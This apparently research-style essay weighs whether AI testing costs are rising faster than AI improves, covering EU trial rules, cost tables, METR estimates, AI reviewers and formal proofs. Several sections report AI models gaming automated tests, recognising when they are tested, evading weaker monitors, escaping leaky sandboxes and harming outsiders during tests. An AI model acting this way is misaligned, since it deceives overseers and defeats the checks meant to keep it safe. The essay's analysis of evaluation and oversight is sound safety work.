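Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance, thinks society already experiments on people far too freely. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Taylor contrasts the rules that followed Nuremberg and Tuskegee with today's trials of digital technology, such as biometric payment systems tested in refugee camps and free housing for families who live in a permanent marketing experiment. People in those positions can't easily refuse. Taylor describes generative AI as an extreme case with "no formal mechanism for considering potential harms", and argues that sandboxes make little sense for a technology already built into the software everyone uses.

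Article 60 addresses part of this criticism, since applicants in the hiring trial would know about the experiment and could leave it, but it doesn't meet the demand for ethics review. Consent alone is weak protection for someone who needs a job, and an independent board could consider whether the trial should be run on these applicants at all. Requiring this review would add some delay and expense, but much less than a drug trial involves. The authority could exempt silent trials in which the tool doesn't influence anyone's application.

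Taylor's argument is strongest where no formal trial takes place. A company that changes a released chatbot for millions of users may learn as much as it would from a trial, without asking for their consent. Making trials harder to run would not prevent this and could push more companies to launch before testing. For high-risk uses, the EU could require a supervised trial before sale, so that companies could no longer avoid asking for consent by skipping the trial. Hiring tools would then be regulated more like drugs, but they would also be slower and more expensive to develop.

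## Is testing becoming more expensive faster than AI is improving?

If the EU required a supervised trial before sale, a hiring tool could spend a year in testing while newer, better models than the one it uses came out. Whether testing in general is falling behind AI depends on what one compares. Testing might take a growing share of developers' spending, or a test might last longer than the gap between one model and the next. Or testers might afford every test they can think of and still not be able to show that a system is as safe as the stakes require.

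| Case | Main cost | What lowered it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | Large phase 3 trials | Phases, early stopping, shared control groups | Rare reactions appear only after approval |
| Driverless cars | Years of driving, with risk to other road users | Simulation, paying passengers, expansion city by city | Too few deaths for a firm comparison |
| Hospital AI | Years of waiting for patients' outcomes | Silent trials, existing screening programmes | Clinics could buy a newer version before the result |
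| Novices in a laboratory | Staff, equipment and $1.9 million | Harmless stand-in tasks | Small effects, and anything about newer models |
| Agent benchmarks | Writing, timing and marking long tasks | Fewer tasks, marking by AI, shared logs | A ranking doesn't show a low failure rate |
| Cybersecurity tests | Intrusions into real systems, suspended tests | Isolation, live monitoring, simulated replays | Less realism, and sandboxes that may leak |
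| Claude Mythos Preview | Delayed access for most users | Selected partners, filters on dangerous topics | Misuse that only a wide release reveals |
| EU real-world trials | Recruiting people who consent | Advice in sandboxes, approval after 30 days' silence | Companies may skip the trial |

Computing is the main expense only when running a finished benchmark. In other kinds of testing, most of the expense comes from people's time or from waiting to see how people are affected. Simulation, silent trials and sandboxes made it cheap to repeat situations that testers already knew about, but rare and unforeseen failures were still mostly discovered in real use.

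### The share of development spending

Human trials account for $965 million of the $1.4 billion in direct spending per approved drug, or about 69%. The known costs of testing AI models are far smaller. Cottier estimates in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that evaluating new abilities thoroughly and on time costs perhaps millions of dollars a year.

Meanwhile, the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* If spending rose with revenue, a company that spent $5 million on testing in 2024 would have needed to spend $23.5 million in 2025 to keep testing at the same share of its spending, enough for a dozen trials like Active Site's. The direct cost of testing has therefore probably fallen as a share of the largest developers'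 spending.

The direct cost of testing doesn't include delays. Anthropic gave up nine weeks of public sales of its best model in 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training after the July incidents. These delays may well have cost more than the tests did.

### Falling prices and new abilities

Cottier describes two opposing trends. One is that the price of a given level of performance, such as matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions, has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the case. Even at the slowest of these rates, matching o1's performance on PaperBench's 20 papers, which cost about $8,000, would cost about $900 a year later.

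But reasoning models do better on many tasks the longer they run, so finding out what the newest one can do means running it at length while it is still expensive. A tester who waits a year for the price to drop learns what models could do a year earlier. By then many other people can afford to use those abilities, including people who want to misuse them. Cottier thinks this is a reason to pay for the expensive tests early, because they show what will soon be widely available. The argument is good, but it means that falling prices do the least to reduce the cost of the tests most useful for safety.

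### An illustration with two doubling times

How fast the cost of testing grows depends on what drives it. Suppose a test costs $1 million today, or 1% of a developer's budget. The tasks that AI can complete double in length every four months, and the harm that one failure can do doubles every year. Computing prices fall ninefold a year, and the budget grows 4.7-fold a year, as revenue did in 2025.

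The four-month doubling time for task length is close to a recent estimate. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post based on METR's data, finds that task length has been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, though it predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The one-year doubling time for harm is a guess.

**Illustration: hypothetical costs after two years**

| What the cost follows | Example | Change | New cost | Share of budget |
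|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing prices | Rerunning today's benchmark | ÷ 81 | $12,000 | 0.0006% |
| Task length and computing prices | Running agents on ever longer tasks | × 0.8 | $790,000 | 0.04% |
| Stakes | Running more trials to rule out rarer failures | × 4 | $4 million | 0.2% |
| Task length | Paying experts to do or mark the tasks | × 64 | $64 million | 2.9% |
| Task length and stakes | Paying experts to mark more trials, each of them longer | × 256 | $256 million | 11.6% |

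Task length grows 64-fold over the two years. By that measure, testing costs grow faster than AI improves only in the last row, and they grow faster than the budget in the last two rows.

The result for expert work depends on the doubling time. If task length doubled every 196 days, METR's longer-run figure, tasks would be only 13 times as long after two years. Paying experts would then cost $13 million, or 0.6% of the budget, so the share spent on them would fall instead of nearly tripling. The share in the last row would still rise, to 2.4%.

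Most real tests combine several of these costs, and the fastest-growing one soon makes up most of the total. If a test costs $1 million today, with $10,000 going to experts and the rest to rerunning old tasks, then two years later the experts cost $640,000 and the reruns $12,000. A tester can avoid this by keeping the tasks short, which makes the test less realistic, or by having AI do the experts' work.

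### When the next model comes first

In the first half of 2026, a major new model appeared roughly every two months. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was twice its estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and released Fable 5 in June.

METR can measure a model's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, in a week or two. If that length grows tenfold a year, it rises by at most 9% during the measurement. Active Site's trial took almost eight months from its first session to the published results, long enough for a 4.5-fold rise at the same rate.

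The gap may be closing further. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

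The estimate depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI doing some of the research. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can check the index but little else.

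They also can't test the models that matter most here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once the data included more of Anthropic's internal models. Anyone looking only at public models could have concluded that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

Faster development makes a test of fixed length take up a larger share of the schedule. Suppose a company develops a model for six months and then tests it for one month, so that testing takes 14% of the time. If development shrinks to three months, testing takes 25%.

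In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Computing power also contributes to progress, so for the overall pace to double, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and labour. If these matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays on its previous trend, research labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive, the square of the increase in algorithmic progress. Each discovery also makes the next one harder, which brings Cotra's estimate to about 10. This is a rough calculation by someone who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report. Even if the true figure is five, testers would fall further behind wherever they have to wait for biology, because AI can't make interval cancers appear or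 human cells grow five times as fast.

Reviews of the companies' own safety evidence also arrive late. METR (2026) published its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May, a month after selected organisations began using the more capable Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models as of 15 July. METR published its two reviews of that report on 20 October and 5 November.

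### AI that checks AI

For some checks there is no realistic alternative to AI. A person who spent ten minutes on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed after the July incidents would need about 770 working years.

An AI reviewer can also miss things. Anthropic's first search for incidents relied on AI agents and missed the fourth one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company found the overlooked transcripts while collecting material for METR, so the outside review helped before the reviewers reached any conclusion.

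The rule of three gives a weaker bound when reviewers miss failures. If a reviewer catches only a share s of failures and flags none in n trials, the failure rate is below about 3/(sn) instead of 3/n. A reviewer that catches half of all failures doubles the number of trials needed for the same bound, which adds little cost when AI does the reviewing. Measuring s is harder because it requires a collection of known failures, and nobody has collected the rare ones.

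Testers can create failures artificially. METR, for example, gave agents a hidden second task and had another model monitor them for it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) shows that the monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent, so a cheap monitor that works on today's agents may fail on next year's.

When an AI reviews test outputs, people still have to check its false alarms. Suppose one output in 100,000 is dangerous and the AI wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. A million outputs would then include 10 real failures and produce about 10,000 false alarms. At five minutes each, checking the alarms would take about 830 hours, compared with 83,000 hours for reading everything. That is a hundredth of the work, but it still grows with the number of trials.

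Automatic scoring also measures only what its designers wrote into it. In METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), an agent working on real software projects often wrote code that passed all the test cases but very rarely passed manual review. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but not enough to design useful tests for Kinniment and colleagues.

Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the company's case that its models are safe. Claude may well catch mistakes in the reasoning, but if Claude had a hidden fault, its review could have the same fault.

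### What a proof can rule out

A proof can replace a test entirely for some kinds of failure. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs it had found. Such work used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

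A proof saves on testing because it covers every input at once. A program that reads a 16-byte message can receive about 3 × 10³⁸ different messages, and testing a billion of them every second would take some 10²² years. A proof can show, without any trials, that no message makes the program read beyond its allotted memory. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust Claude. If AI can write a new proof after every update, testers no longer have to restart the count of clean trials whenever the software changes.

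People still have to check the statement that Claude proved. One of Anthropic's examples is a proof about a library for RISC-V, a type of computer chip. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads at once. It also doesn't show that the library computes the right answer. To show that, someone would have to define the right answer precisely and prove that the library computes it.

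Nobody can write a formal definition of correct behavior for most of what a language model does. There is no formal definition of the right insulin dose for every patient, but engineers can define a maximum dose per hour and prove that an insulin pump's software never exceeds it. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, list formal verification among the tools for controlling AI, alongside monitoring and limited permissions.

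Proofs could also make sandboxes safer by ruling out some of the software flaws through which an agent might escape. They would have done little to prevent the incidents that Anthropic and AISI disclosed in 2026, because the internet connection was already open.

### What METR could and couldn't confirm

The failures that worry developers most are the hardest to state formally or to count. One is misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's case that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would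 detect a higher risk.

Limited ability is the cheapest evidence of safety, since a short test can show that a model fails at a dangerous task. Developers lose this evidence as models improve, and then have to show that a capable model would choose not to do harm, even when it thinks nobody is watching. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

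METR's reviews of a different risk, that AI takes over research and development, ended in a similar way. In May, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's original evidence. That evidence included a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed because of evidence gathered after the release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

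More money wouldn't solve this by itself. METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, which is $110,000 of labour at $100 an hour. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. If a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether its training made it safer or just taught it to pass, so testers can't yet get the assurance that the stakes require about this kind of failure, however much they spend.

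### Does expensive testing slow AI down?

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the need for safety will keep AI's effects gradual in the areas where mistakes matter most. They separate progress in AI methods from progress in applications. Applications improve through a loop in which a company deploys a product, collects data, improves the product and then expands its use. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, went through this loop in hours because losing a game did no harm. Driverless cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much their use could expand in each round.

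The argument applies where mistakes have serious consequences and simulation is poor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit in medicine and economic policy, where learning something new may require experiments on people. They write that societies probably won't let such experiments grow quickly, and shouldn't. Developers who test before release still need these rounds, because they fail to foresee how people will use a product. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because nobody had expected conversations to last that long.

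Long observation periods would limit the effect of faster AI research. Suppose a medical AI takes three months to improve and six months to observe in use. Halving the improvement time shortens each round from nine months to seven and a half, or by 17%. Better simulation would help more, as it has with driverless cars, because it can shorten the observation period.

One objection is that companies can deploy a system without paying for the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies do this when other people bear the consequences of failure, and that regulation and liability can shift those consequences to the companies. They also think careless companies do worse in the market, and point out that Waymo, which was cautious, pulled ahead of Uber and Cruise. This works when people can see failures and trace them to a company. But Epic's sepsis model, which Narayanan and Kapoor use as an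 example of why adoption is slow, had spread to hundreds of hospitals before outsiders showed how poorly it worked.

Another objection is that developers need nobody's approval to use a model internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it was a pilot that depended on the companies' participation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect both the benefits and the risks of AI to come mainly from deployment, and think AI will automate its own development gradually. In the July incidents, models harmed outsiders during tests, which counts against the first claim. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress counts against the second, though less clearly, because a doubling of speed over a year could still be gradual. Neither the incidents nor the estimate shows that a better model can be used on patients without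 a trial.

Competition also rewards companies for moving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies competed by cutting safety until regulation made them pay for the harm. They exclude military AI from their analysis. Their argument is more convincing for a single industry than for a general-purpose model, whose failures could fall under many regulators or none.

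*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, accepts that adoption in safety-critical fields is slow but objects that this is evidence about institutions, not about AI. The cost of testing, however, depends on institutions, because they decide whether anyone has to run the test. The objection does reveal a weakness in the forecast, since a government can drop a testing requirement much faster than anyone can make the test cheaper.

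Slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute. An attacker doesn't have to redesign a hospital's workflow or persuade a regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan see some value in voluntary tests before release, which could give defenders time to prepare, but they think restricting access can give defenders a few months at most. They would rather invest in resilience, for example by helping schools and hospitals find flaws in their software and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Resilience would also make testing less risky, because each failure would do less harm.

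### The missing data

To measure whether testing costs are rising faster than AI is improving, researchers would need the cost of comparable tests at several points in time. Of the eight cases, only the drug industry has roughly comparable figures, from successive surveys by DiMasi's team. Active Site has run its laboratory trial only once. Benchmark costs are available for many models, but the tasks and scaffolds change along with the models.

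AI companies don't usually report what they spend on safety testing separately from other research, and some work serves both purposes. A test that reveals a dangerous ability may also help the company improve the model. Figures for how long testing delays a release are even harder to find, because outsiders rarely know when a company would have released a model without the testing.

Nobody has measured how fast the stakes are growing, either. Researchers would need records of how much harm AI failures do and how often people use the systems, and companies other than Waymo publish little of either. Language model developers could make a useful start by publishing the hours, money and delay that went into testing each release, then reporting a year later which serious failures the tests had missed.
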